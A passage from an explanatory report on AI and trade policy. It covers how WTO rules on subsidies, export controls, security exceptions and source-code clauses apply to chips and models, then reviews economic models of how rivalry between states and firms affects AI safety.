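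The scenarios assume that gaps close without showing what would close them. AI also helps high-skilled workers most in the first scenario, but medium-skilled workers most in the other catch-up scenarios for infrastructure and use. Better infrastructure may therefore explain only part of poor countries' extra gain.

Even the most favourable result would leave large income differences between countries. A gain of 15.3 per cent adds $153 to an average income of $1,000, while a gain of 12.4 per cent adds $6,200 to an average income of $50,000.

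### Countries that can neither subsidise nor retaliate

Governments of high-income and upper-middle-income countries account for more than 98 per cent of subsidy measures for AI-related products, according to the WTO. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, countries that don't subsidise lose when the United States and China do. A large economy could respond with subsidies or tariffs of its own, but a poor country has little money for subsidies and buys too little for its tariffs to affect foreign companies or world prices. Its tariffs would mainly make its own imports more expensive.

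National programmes in richer countries can add to these losses while chips are scarce. If extra government orders raised the price of a chip from $30,000 to $33,000, a low-income country that needed 1,000 chips for its universities and hospitals would have to pay $3 million more, and the money would go to chip companies abroad. Its firms would also be excluded if richer countries reserved public contracts for one another. However, it would gain if those countries published models that it could use for free.

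Poor countries are also much further behind in using AI. In a 2025 survey by the WTO and the International Chamber of Commerce, two thirds of firms in high-income countries used it, compared with less than a third in low-income ones. Some barriers, such as slow internet and too few trained people, take years and money to fix. Others are the countries' own policies. Some low-income countries' WTO commitments allow tariffs of up to 45 per cent on goods needed for AI, and any government that charges such rates makes computers more expensive for its own hospitals and firms.

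## What trade law forbids and allows

A country too poor to subsidise AI, or to retaliate against countries that do, can still complain that those countries have broken a trade agreement. The main trade agreements are the WTO's, which has 166 members. Governments negotiated most of them before 1995 and none mentions AI, so lawyers have to work out how rules written for steel, textiles and banking apply to chips and trained models.

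### Two duties of equal treatment

Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a WTO member that gives an advantage to goods from or bound for one country must give it to similar goods from or bound for every other member. If Malaysian chips enter a country duty-free, similar Vietnamese chips must too. Countries that sign a free-trade agreement may give each other better terms.

Under the national-treatment rule, a government must treat foreign goods no worse than domestic ones once they have crossed the border. It may charge a tariff at the border, up to a ceiling it has agreed to, but it may not, for example, forbid private hospitals from buying foreign scanners.

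National treatment doesn't apply when a government buys goods for its own use, unless it has joined a separate agreement on public purchasing. It also allows a government to pay subsidies only to domestic producers. China's order that state-funded data centres use domestic chips is exempt only if the government is buying the chips for its own use. A data centre that sells computing time to companies probably doesn't qualify, even if it was built with public money.

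### Goods or services?

Chips and servers are goods, but renting a server over the internet or paying to send questions to a model in a foreign data centre is a service. Trade in services falls under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which is much weaker than the one for goods.

| | Goods | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of foreign countries | All goods | All services, apart from listed exemptions |
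| Equal treatment of foreign and domestic suppliers | All goods | Only in industries a member has listed, on the terms it stated |
| Subsidies | Detailed limits | A promise to negotiate limits |
| Export restrictions | Banned, apart from taxes and exceptions | No general ban |
| Technical rules and tests | May not restrict trade more than necessary | Looser duties, mostly in listed industries |

Trade law's ban on export restrictions covers goods but not services, and this difference determines which American restrictions other countries can challenge. A ban on selling chips to a Chinese company restricts exports of a good. The November 2026 rule on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies mainly restricts a service, as did the June order that withdrew Anthropic's models.

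A country's trade commitments on services can cover more than its government expected. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that the United States had opened its market to online gambling companies in Antigua, although American negotiators said they had never meant to. A country that included computer services in its commitments in the 1990s may also have opened its market to AI services that didn't exist then. No WTO panel has ruled on this, or on whether a downloaded model is a good or a service.

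### Customs duties on downloads

From 1998, WTO members regularly renewed a promise not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, including software and audiovisual content, as IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) recounts. The promise expired on 30 March 2026 at a ministerial conference in Cameroon, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) said that 164 members had agreed to extend it to the end of 2030 and that Brazil and Turkey had blocked the extension. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported that the WTO's General Council met in October without deciding the matter.

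A government may therefore put a tariff on downloaded AI models unless some other agreement forbids it. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects little immediate effect, since such a duty takes time to set up and many countries have agreed in other treaties not to charge one. The promise not to charge such duties also lapsed between 1999 and 2001. The duty would be hard to collect, because a download doesn't pass through a customs post and a free model has no price to tax.

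An electronic commerce agreement among 67 WTO members would permanently ban these duties between them. Other members have blocked its adoption as a formal WTO agreement. In October the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to be the official keeper of the agreement, while the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026).

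### A chip-factory grant

The WTO's agreement on subsidies applies only to goods. It defines a subsidy as a government's financial contribution that leaves the recipient better off and is specific to certain firms or industries (Zhou 2026, *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*).

The WTO's subsidies agreement bans subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic inputs. Any other specific subsidy is "actionable", meaning that a foreign government can act against it only by showing harm to its own interests, usually lost sales or lower prices for its producers. The government can complain to a WTO panel, or investigate and charge an extra duty on the subsidised imports. A panel doesn't weigh this harm against what foreign customers gain from cheaper goods, so a subsidy can break the rules even if it makes the rest of the world better off.

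These extra duties substantially reduce the revenue growth that firms get from subsidies. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Policy and Retaliatory Protection under the WTO*, matched Chinese firms' subsidies between 2000 and 2016 with foreign duties on subsidised or unfairly cheap exports. Raising a firm's subsidy by one percentage point of its output increased its revenue by 1.2 per cent over five years. Without the duties, the increase would have been 1.5 per cent. They estimate that the duties removed about a quarter of the growth, though these rounded figures imply a fifth.

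A grant towards building a chip factory is clearly a subsidy, but it is lawful until another member shows harm. *Chip Security* (Kim, 2025) argues that the American CHIPS Act would also breach both duties of equal treatment. The claim about national treatment is doubtful for a plain grant, because the GATT lets governments limit subsidies to domestic producers. China might have a stronger case against the act's "guardrails", which forbid recipients to expand chip production in China. No panel has ruled on either argument.

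The law is clearer when a subsidy requires domestic inputs. Under the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law of 2022, clean-electricity projects could claim a larger tax credit if all their steel and iron was American and a minimum share of their components was American-made. For most projects, that share rose from 40 to 55 per cent, according to South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026). China complained, and in January 2026 a WTO panel found that the credits were banned subsidies. The United States had admitted that the credits broke the rules but relied on an exception in its defence.

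The same reasoning could make two AI policies unlawful, because both may tie state support to the use of domestic goods. China would do this if it funded data centres only when they used Chinese chips. The EU's proposed second Chips Act would do it if it rewarded buyers for choosing European inputs over imported ones. Such policies are often beggar-thyself, since the buyers pay more, yet trade law treats them more severely than a simple grant that takes sales from foreign producers.

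Governments sometimes settle such complaints quickly. In 2004 the United States challenged tax support for Chinese chipmakers, and the two countries reached a deal in four months, according to International Tax Review's *US and China negotiate end to semiconductor row*.

### Free computing time for domestic start-ups

Free computing time on a state supercomputer is a financial contribution, just as cash is. The limits on subsidies apply if a start-up uses that time to design a robot, but not if it trains a chatbot that it sells over the internet, because it is then producing a service. The same government voucher for computing time may therefore be open to challenge for one company and not for another.

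Aaronson warns that excluding foreign firms from computing schemes could violate the norm of non-discrimination. For services, whether it does depends on what the government has promised. A government that listed computer services in its trade commitments without conditions must treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones, including when it grants subsidies. But many governments added conditions. The EU reserved the right to limit subsidies to companies established there and made no promise on research subsidies, so its AI factories are probably safe from challenge even though they admit only European entities.

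Trade law clearly allows a government to subsidise AI services, and to exclude foreigners where it has made no promise to include them. No one knows how a panel would treat a scheme that trains downloadable models.

### A ban on chip exports

GATT Article XI forbids bans, quotas and restrictive licences on imports and exports, but it allows taxes. This is economically odd, because a tax can have the same effect as a quota. In the earlier rare-earth example, an export tax of 8 a tonne would be as much a beggar-thy-neighbour policy as the quota, and the only difference would be that the profit went to the government instead of the mining companies. China promised to give up most export taxes when it joined the WTO, but most members have made no such promise.

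In December 2022 China complained to the WTO about American chip controls. It argued that the controls breach Article XI by restricting exports, and the most-favoured-nation rule by treating China worse than other destinations. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, calls the outcome "a surprisingly close call". No panel has decided whether an export control imposed for security reasons breaches either rule.

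Several older rulings help China. In 1988 a panel found that Japan had restricted chip exports by taking up to three months to issue licences. In 1999 another panel held that an import licence is itself a restriction if officials may refuse it. American officials refuse most export licences for the best chips as a matter of policy.

The United States could reply that Article XI was meant for licences that divide up a quota. A 2012 ruling on Chinese raw materials also suggests that a licence is acceptable if it only carries out a measure that an exception already justifies and officials' discretion has clear limits. But Article XI forbids restrictions imposed through "export licences or other measures", and none of its own exceptions mentions security, so the wording favours China. The United States would then have to rely on the GATT's separate security exception.

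The 1999 ruling is also a problem for China, which licenses imports of Nvidia's H200 case by case. This licensing restricts imports, so China would need an exception too.

### Who judges a security claim?

GATT Article XXI lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in three situations: when the action concerns nuclear materials, when it concerns trade in arms or other goods meant to supply a military, and when it is taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations".

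The United States holds that each country judges for itself whether the exception applies, and this view long prevailed. In 1949 Czechoslovakia challenged American export licences and objected that practically anything could add to a country's "war potential". The other governments rejected its complaint by 17 votes to 1, without examining whether the licences broke any other rule.

Since 2019, panels have insisted on reviewing such claims. They let a government define its own security interests, within reason, but decide for themselves whether there is an emergency and whether the measure is plausibly connected to those interests.

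| Panel ruling | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2019 | Limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia | Justified, given the armed conflict |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Obstacles to Qatari companies hiring lawyers | Justified by a regional crisis |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Refusal to prosecute piracy of Qatari broadcasts | Unjustified, for lack of a plausible link to security |
| United States, 2022 | Tariffs on steel and aluminium | Unjustified, for lack of an emergency |
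| United States, 2022 | "China" labels on goods from Hong Kong | Unjustified, since relations had not nearly broken down |

By this standard, the United States would struggle to show that its rivalry with China is an emergency. Jaffe thinks the United States would have a better argument that its controls concern goods supplied to a military, because Chinese military bodies have obtained Nvidia chips. He draws on the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, who proposes considering how likely a product is to reach a military, how useful it would be to that military, and whether the countries are in military tension.

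No panel has applied this part of the exception in a contested case. It would fit a ban on selling chips to a weapons laboratory, but it fits less well when the buyer is ByteDance or when the government also says it wants to preserve a technological lead. China emphasises that second aim in its complaint. It could also cite the American decision to allow H200 sales for a 25 per cent payment, which suggests that refusing those sales wasn't necessary.

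The payment may also breach WTO rules. The United States collects it as a tariff under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, the section it also used for the steel and aluminium tariffs. It has promised not to charge tariffs on chips, so it would again have to argue that national security justifies the tariff.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

A WTO ruling binds the parties only once members adopt it, and they can't adopt one that is under appeal. The Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case and has had too few since December 2019, because the United States blocks appointments. On 24 November 2026 it blocked them for the 102nd time, against a proposal by 132 members, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States says the judges invented rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and lists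 56 examples.

A government that loses can therefore avoid a binding ruling by appealing to a court that has no judges. The United States did this after both of the security rulings it lost in 2022. Bahamas Trade Info's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026) reports that it did so again in February 2026 over its clean-electricity credits. Of the security rulings in the table, members have adopted only the one on Russia.

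Some WTO members, including China, the EU and Japan, have agreed to send appeals between themselves to arbitrators, so a case between two of them can still end in a binding decision. The United States has not joined the agreement.

This may help explain why China has not taken its chip complaint further. USTR's page *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the case as pending, and Jaffe confirms that it had not reached a panel by early 2026. A victory would have some diplomatic value, but the United States could appeal and keep its controls. China has found it more effective to restrict exports of its own minerals.

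The rules may also change. At the October meeting, the United States repeated that reforming the most-favoured-nation rule was one of its priorities, according to Trade β Blog.

### A safety test before sale

If a government requires every AI-controlled surgical robot to pass a safety test, the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies, because a robot is a good. The test must treat similar foreign and domestic robots alike and must not restrict trade more than its purpose requires. The government should base the test on an international standard if a suitable one exists, and give other WTO members a chance to comment on the draft.

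The agreement doesn't limit how safe a government may want its products to be. When Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, the appeal judges upheld the ban in 2001. They rejected the argument that France should have relied on controlled use of asbestos, because controlled use would not have achieved the level of protection France had chosen. They also said a government may rely in good faith on a qualified minority of scientists. This ruling would help governments defend AI rules, because experts disagree about the dangers.

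If the government instead tests a chatbot that people use over the internet, the agreement on technical barriers doesn't apply. In the industries it has listed under GATS, the government must still apply its rules reasonably, objectively and impartially, and it may also need to give foreign suppliers equal treatment.

A government whose safety test breaches one of these duties can invoke the general exceptions in Article XX of the GATT and a similar article of the GATS. They permit measures necessary to protect life or health, among other aims. A government should rarely need them for a safety test that applies equally to everyone.

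No WTO panel has ruled on a requirement to test AI models. If one did, the hardest question would probably be how much evidence a government needs of a danger that hasn't yet caused harm. France could point to people who had died from asbestos, while a regulator worried that a model might help someone make a biological weapon would have only experiments and expert opinion.

### How to recognise disguised protection

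Governments seldom admit to protectionism, so panels decide whether a measure is protectionist mainly from how it works. Under Article XX, they ask whether the measure was designed for the aim the government claims, whether it is necessary for that aim, and whether the government applies it without unjustified discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

The American clean-electricity credits failed at the first step. The United States said the credits protected public morals against Chinese misconduct, including forced labour and theft. According to Zhou, the panel accepted that Americans regard both as immoral. But the law referred to economic and security concerns, and a bonus for using American steel didn't discourage anyone from buying Chinese steel in particular. The panel also noted that the United States was itself using subsidies to regain dominance in certain industries,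 which weakened its claim to find such conduct immoral.

Exemptions for domestic suppliers are often the best evidence that a rule is discriminatory. In 2009 the United States banned flavoured cigarettes to keep young people from smoking. The ban covered clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but not menthol ones, which were mostly American. In 2012 the WTO's appeal judges accepted the health aim but found the ban discriminatory, because menthol also makes smoking more attractive to the young. In the online gambling case, the United States lost partly because it couldn't show that its ban also applied to American companies taking bets on horse races.

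A threshold for testing AI models would raise the same issue. Suppose a country has ten models on sale, six foreign and four domestic, and tests only those trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The threshold catches all six foreign models and no domestic ones. This could be innocent if the domestic models are weaker and less dangerous. But if two of them match the foreign models at tasks such as designing cyberattacks, the threshold exempts models that pose a similar danger. A rule based on measured ability would protect the public better and discriminate less.

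The way a test is administered can also keep foreign developers out. If a government accepts results only from its own laboratory, and foreign developers wait nine months for an appointment while domestic ones wait one, the rule is hard to defend even if everyone takes the same test. A panel would ask whether accepting results from approved laboratories abroad was a reasonably available alternative and would protect the public just as well. That alternative might not meet both conditions if the test uses secret information about weapons.

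These methods are better at detecting discrimination than bad motives. A country with no AI developers has no domestic firms to favour, so it could impose a needlessly strict test without arousing suspicion. Such a test would mostly deprive the country's own people of useful services.

### Data and source-code clauses

Many regional trade agreements go further than WTO agreements on digital trade. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), in force since 2020, bars governments from blocking business transfers of data or requiring companies to keep their computers in the country. A government may still restrict transfers for a legitimate public purpose if the restrictions are no greater than necessary.

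The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which includes China and Japan, has similar clauses but lets each government decide which restrictions are necessary. It also bars other members from disputing restrictions that a government considers essential to its security. China can therefore keep most of its data rules while belonging to an agreement that promises free data flows.

The USMCA also bars governments from demanding a foreign company's source code, or the algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling its software. Companies wanted such clauses because they feared that officials would pass their secrets to local competitors. Critics worry that the clauses will also keep regulators from inspecting AI systems for bias or danger.

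Under an exception in the USMCA, a regulator or court may require a company to hand over code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", but must keep the code confidential. An inspector who suspects that a lending system discriminates can demand its code. It is less clear that a regulator could demand code from every developer before sale, since a routine requirement may not count as a specific examination. The government could still invoke the agreement's general exceptions, but it would have to show that the demand was necessary.

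Other agreements set different limits. The trans-Pacific CPTPP, whose members include Japan, Canada and Britain, protects only mass-market software, excludes software for critical infrastructure, and has no explicit exception for inspections. The 2020 agreement between the EU and Britain confirms that the general exceptions apply to certification procedures, which is closer to what a test before sale would need. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in the WTO talks on electronic commerce, saying it wanted room to debate its own rules, and the resulting 67-member agreement has no such clause.

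The source-code clauses probably obstruct AI inspection less than critics fear, because source code reveals little about how a large model behaves. A model's abilities depend on the weights it acquires in training, and inspectors learn most by testing the model, which none of the clauses forbids a government to require. Whether weights count as source code, or as an algorithm expressed in it, is untested. If they do, a routine demand to examine a foreign model's weights before sale could breach the USMCA clause, but a demand for repeated test access would not.

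The EU's AI Act takes roughly this approach for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Authorities may demand the source code only if they need it to check that a system complies, and only after tests and the developer's documents have proved insufficient.

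## The argument that rivalry between states lowers AI safety

Trade law lets a government demand almost any level of safety from AI products, provided it treats foreign and domestic suppliers alike. But a government that fears falling behind a rival may not want to demand much. The argument that rivalry lowers safety has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety work costs a developer time or performance.
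2. Being ahead of the rival is worth a great deal to each state.
3. Each state bears only part of the harm that an accident with its AI would do.
4. So each state accepts more risk than all of them would choose together.

### How sound are the premises?

Testing a model for four more months usually delays its release by four months, and chips running safety experiments can't be used at the same time to train a stronger model. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, call this loss of time and computing power the "safety tax", a term from the researcher Paul Christiano. They accept that the tax may be zero or even negative when only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that often crashed. Even then, safety and performance can conflict, because a car that drives itself in cities as well as on motorways is more useful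 but harder to make equally safe.

Safety work is most likely to pay for itself when it prevents harm that buyers notice. A company won't renew its contract for a chatbot that invents invoices, but it has much less reason to care whether the chatbot would help a stranger make a weapon. The first premise is therefore more plausible for rare, very large dangers than for everyday faults. Nobody seems to have measured how much of developers' safety work pays for itself.

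The second premise doesn't require a race with a finish line or a dominant winner. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of whose profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Neither firm ever wins outright, but under some conditions both develop AI as fast as they can.

Going first can also be a disadvantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms sometimes delay releasing AI to learn from a rival's experiments. But when the first firm to enter has a large enough advantage, competition makes firms release AI too early. Early release is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

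Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended partly on what their opponent had just done, and players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Players' general attitude to risk did not fully explain this. But they weren't risking anyone's life or answering to voters, so governments may behave differently.

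To illustrate the third premise, suppose an accident with American AI would do $300 billion of damage in the United States and $700 billion elsewhere. A $5 billion precaution would make the accident one percentage point less likely. It is worth $10 billion to the world but only $3 billion to the United States, which therefore has no reason to take it alone. If the damage at home were $600 billion, the precaution would be worth $6 billion to Americans, and a selfish but well-informed government would take it.

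The same reasoning suggests that states should be very careful about accidents that could destroy them. But a state can't protect itself from such an accident just by staying out of the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms may keep racing even when they expect to lose more than they gain from building AGI. They would suffer a catastrophe caused by a rival even if they quit, so they might as well try to win.

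### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives the standard model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. When µ is large, teams differ more in capability, so cutting safety has less effect on who wins.

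The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams, with µ and e both equal to 1, start with a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster. This reduces its expected value by 0.005, leaving a net gain of 0.003.

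The cut is therefore worthwhile, and both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain equals the loss. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent. Each team still wins half the time, just as it would if both had chosen complete safety, so neither has gained anything from the extra risk. With n teams, the safety level they settle on is:

s = µ ÷ (e × n), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

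Armstrong and his co-authors also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the percentage chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| Less enmity (e = 0.5) | 0 | 56 | 42 |
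| Capability matters more (µ = 2) | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| Five teams | 80 | 83 | 83 |

In this model, less enmity between teams and a larger role for capability always reduce the risk. The risk is higher when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead. But making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own, for example when enmity is 0.5.

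Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can also reduce it. If each team knows only its own capability, and µ is 6 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The model makes two extreme assumptions: the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage, and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) relaxes both. If luck also affects who wins, a small advantage helps less, so the race is usually safer. Publishing capabilities then tends to reduce the risk, because teams that discover their capabilities are far apart compete less. If the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, the risk is higher, because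 losers tend to be weaker teams that take fewer precautions, and because each team relies partly on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

When enmity is 1, the danger in Armstrong and his co-authors' model comes entirely from the wish to win. A team that causes a disaster does its rival no extra harm, because the rival would have been just as unhappy if the AI had worked. The third premise therefore isn't needed for a dangerous race, although it makes the result worse for people outside the race. The model leaves out these people, who would include the populations of most countries in a race between the United States and China.

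### What cheaper computing does to safety

Armstrong and his co-authors take each team's capability as given, but governments can change it by subsidising chips and data centres. Jensen and colleagues study what this does to safety. In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

- performance = B × (computing for performance)^β
- safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

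B and A measure how productive the developer is at performance work and safety work, respectively. Beta (β) and alpha (α) determine how fast performance and safety improve with more computing. Theta (θ) determines how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and "safety" is its chance of avoiding a disaster.

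When all developers are alike, cheaper computing lowers safety if θ is greater than α ÷ β and raises it if θ is smaller. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and computing becomes cheap enough that each developer buys four times as much for both performance and safety. Performance doubles. The extra safety work would also double safety, but the higher performance makes the system harder to make safe, which divides safety by 2^θ.

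Safety rises by 41 per cent if θ is 0.5 and falls by half if θ is 2. A developer that started with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 9 to 1) would have a 93 per cent chance in the first case and 82 per cent in the second. It could avoid the fall by moving more of its computing to safety, but then a rival that didn't do the same would be more likely to win.

Nobody knows which case describes advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got larger. This suggests safety can keep up with capability in some respects. But declining harmful requests is a much easier test than remaining under human control while doing months of research.

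A government can also subsidise a single developer. Unless θ is low, a small subsidy reduces safety, because it mainly intensifies the race. A very large subsidy increases safety, because the other developers become practically unable to compete and the favoured one can spend its cheap computing on safety instead of performance. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes the chance of disaster arbitrarily small. This result depends on the prize being fixed. A developer that wanted more capable AI for its own sake would keep pursuing performance after its rivals had dropped out.

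Whether a government should subsidise the more safety-conscious developer can depend on how much the developers' beliefs about safety differ. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising this developer is better than subsidising its competitor when the competitor thinks safety is very easy. When their beliefs are closer, subsidising the more safety-conscious developer can make a disaster more likely.

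Such results arise partly because a subsidy to one developer also changes how its competitors behave. In a variant of the model, the careful developer is the one that thinks a disaster would be worse. If it receives a subsidy, its careless rival may cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to offset the added risk. Subsidising the careless developer can then be safer, because it becomes less worried about winning and the careful one won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

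Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve their equations exactly, so they checked each claim by computer for many combinations of values. They describe the results as robust observations rather than mathematical proofs.

When states are rivals, subsidies are more likely to fall in the harmful range than the helpful one. To reach the helpful range, a government would have to push its rival almost out of the race, and a large rival state can respond with its own subsidies. If both governments make computing cheaper, the result is closer to the case of identical developers, and safety falls whenever θ is high.

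### More racers, and a danger that restrains them

Researchers have since modelled how the number of competitors and the size of the danger change the result. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms enter, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely. If every middle-sized country paid for its own frontier developer, the danger would therefore increase, unless those developers were too far behind to affect the leaders.

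When there are few firms, each expects to gain from building AGI and spends part of any extra resources on making it safe. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. According to the University of Chicago's research summary *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a public project that put safety first could also make private competitors more cautious.

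Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a race might shorten AI development. The model runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing laboratories take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results show what follows from that scenario and don't predict the actual risk.

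Gan also separates two causes of the race, the contest for the prize and the harm to others that each laboratory ignores. The contest accounts for about 65 per cent of the extra risk if a full-speed race has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and 44 per cent if that chance is 25 per cent. The second and third premises therefore both matter, and their relative importance depends on how dangerous the technology is.

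In the same model, laboratories slow down to the common pace if each immediately publishes all its research on making AI more capable. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's research makes every laboratory's AI more dangerous, including its own. This is an argument against national secrecy, but it works only if everyone publishes, because a country that published alone would help its rivals and learn nothing from them.

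Rivals may hold back when the danger is great, so the premises do not always imply that they will accept too much risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and AI poses no risk as long as its capabilities stay within what this research can handle. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if they raced and by 5 per cent if they kept pace with safety research. Racing would make them jointly better off only if it carried an annual risk of disaster below 5 per cent.

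Each firm decides separately, however. Of the two strategies Fudenberg and Koh compare, racing and restraint, only racing is stable when the risk is low. At a moderate risk, both are stable, so the firms may race only because each expects the other to. When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a time, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results may also apply to the United States and China.

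Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states directly. Each must either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. There are four possible outcomes:

- If both states think losing control of AI would be bad enough, both pause.
- If both fear the rival's victory more, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
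- In between, both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- If the leader expects to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, it may pause while the state behind it races.

Whether states pause AI development depends on how dangerous their governments believe AI to be. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls and expert statements as signs that concern is growing, which would make a pause more likely. But governments may see the danger differently from the public. Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, since neither state can be confident that racing would bring victory.

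These models greatly simplify international politics. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, treats the United States and China as two identical players whose safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. It acknowledges that companies and smaller states also take part, and that players could choose how much to spend on safety research. The models can help check whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but they can't show whether governments have lowered their standards.

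### A race, an unpaid bill or a mistake?

A country can have too little AI safety for three reasons. In a race to the bottom, it weakens a rule to get ahead of a rival. It may also refuse to pay for a precaution because most of the benefit would go to foreigners. Or its officials may misjudge what is good for their own people. In this invented example, a country drops a safety measure in each of these situations. All figures are expected gains or losses.

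| | Race to the bottom | Shared risk | Misjudgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost saved at home | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Profit taken from the rival | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Accidents at home | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| **Home country** | **3** | **5** | **−5** |
| Profit lost abroad | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Accidents abroad | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| **World** | **−20** | **−10** | **−20** |

Only the race to the bottom meets Rodrik's test for a beggar-thy-neighbour policy. A country that drops its safety measures gains 3 only because it takes 8 from its rival, and the world as a whole loses. The rival has the same incentive, so the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If both drop their measures, each suffers from both countries' accidents and ends up 20 worse off.

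A race doesn't always meet the test. Suppose faster development saved the country 16 instead of 10 because its hospitals got useful AI sooner. The country would then gain 1 from dropping the measure even if it took nothing from its rival, and the harm abroad would be a side effect.

In the shared-risk case, the country gains 5 from dropping the measure, whether or not its accidents harm anyone abroad. Preventing those accidents is a global public good. If the other countries together paid it more than 5 to keep the measure, everyone could be better off.

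A country that misjudges its own interest needs better advice more than it needs a treaty. Rodrik's example is the 2008 financial crisis, in which lax American regulation harmed the whole world. He thinks the regulators misjudged the effects on the United States, rather than caring too little about other countries, and so "needed a better sense of the national interest".

Some critics believe that American AI policy is partly a mistake of this kind. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest with China is not a race and isn't worth pursuing. Rendall and colleagues think some people who warn of a Chinese drive for superintelligence are probably sincere, while others may be deliberately exaggerating the threat.

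A mistaken belief can also start a real race through the security dilemma. Correcting the mistake might then not end the race, because each government would have good reason to fear the other.

### Does a secure lead buy time?

Many supporters of a strong national AI industry also worry about safety, and argue that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down at the most dangerous stage without being overtaken. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, Semafor reported. In May, Anthropic, which would profit from weaker Chinese competition, argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in export controls and stopping Chinese developers from copying American models. It said such a lead would also help efforts to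 discuss safety with Chinese experts.

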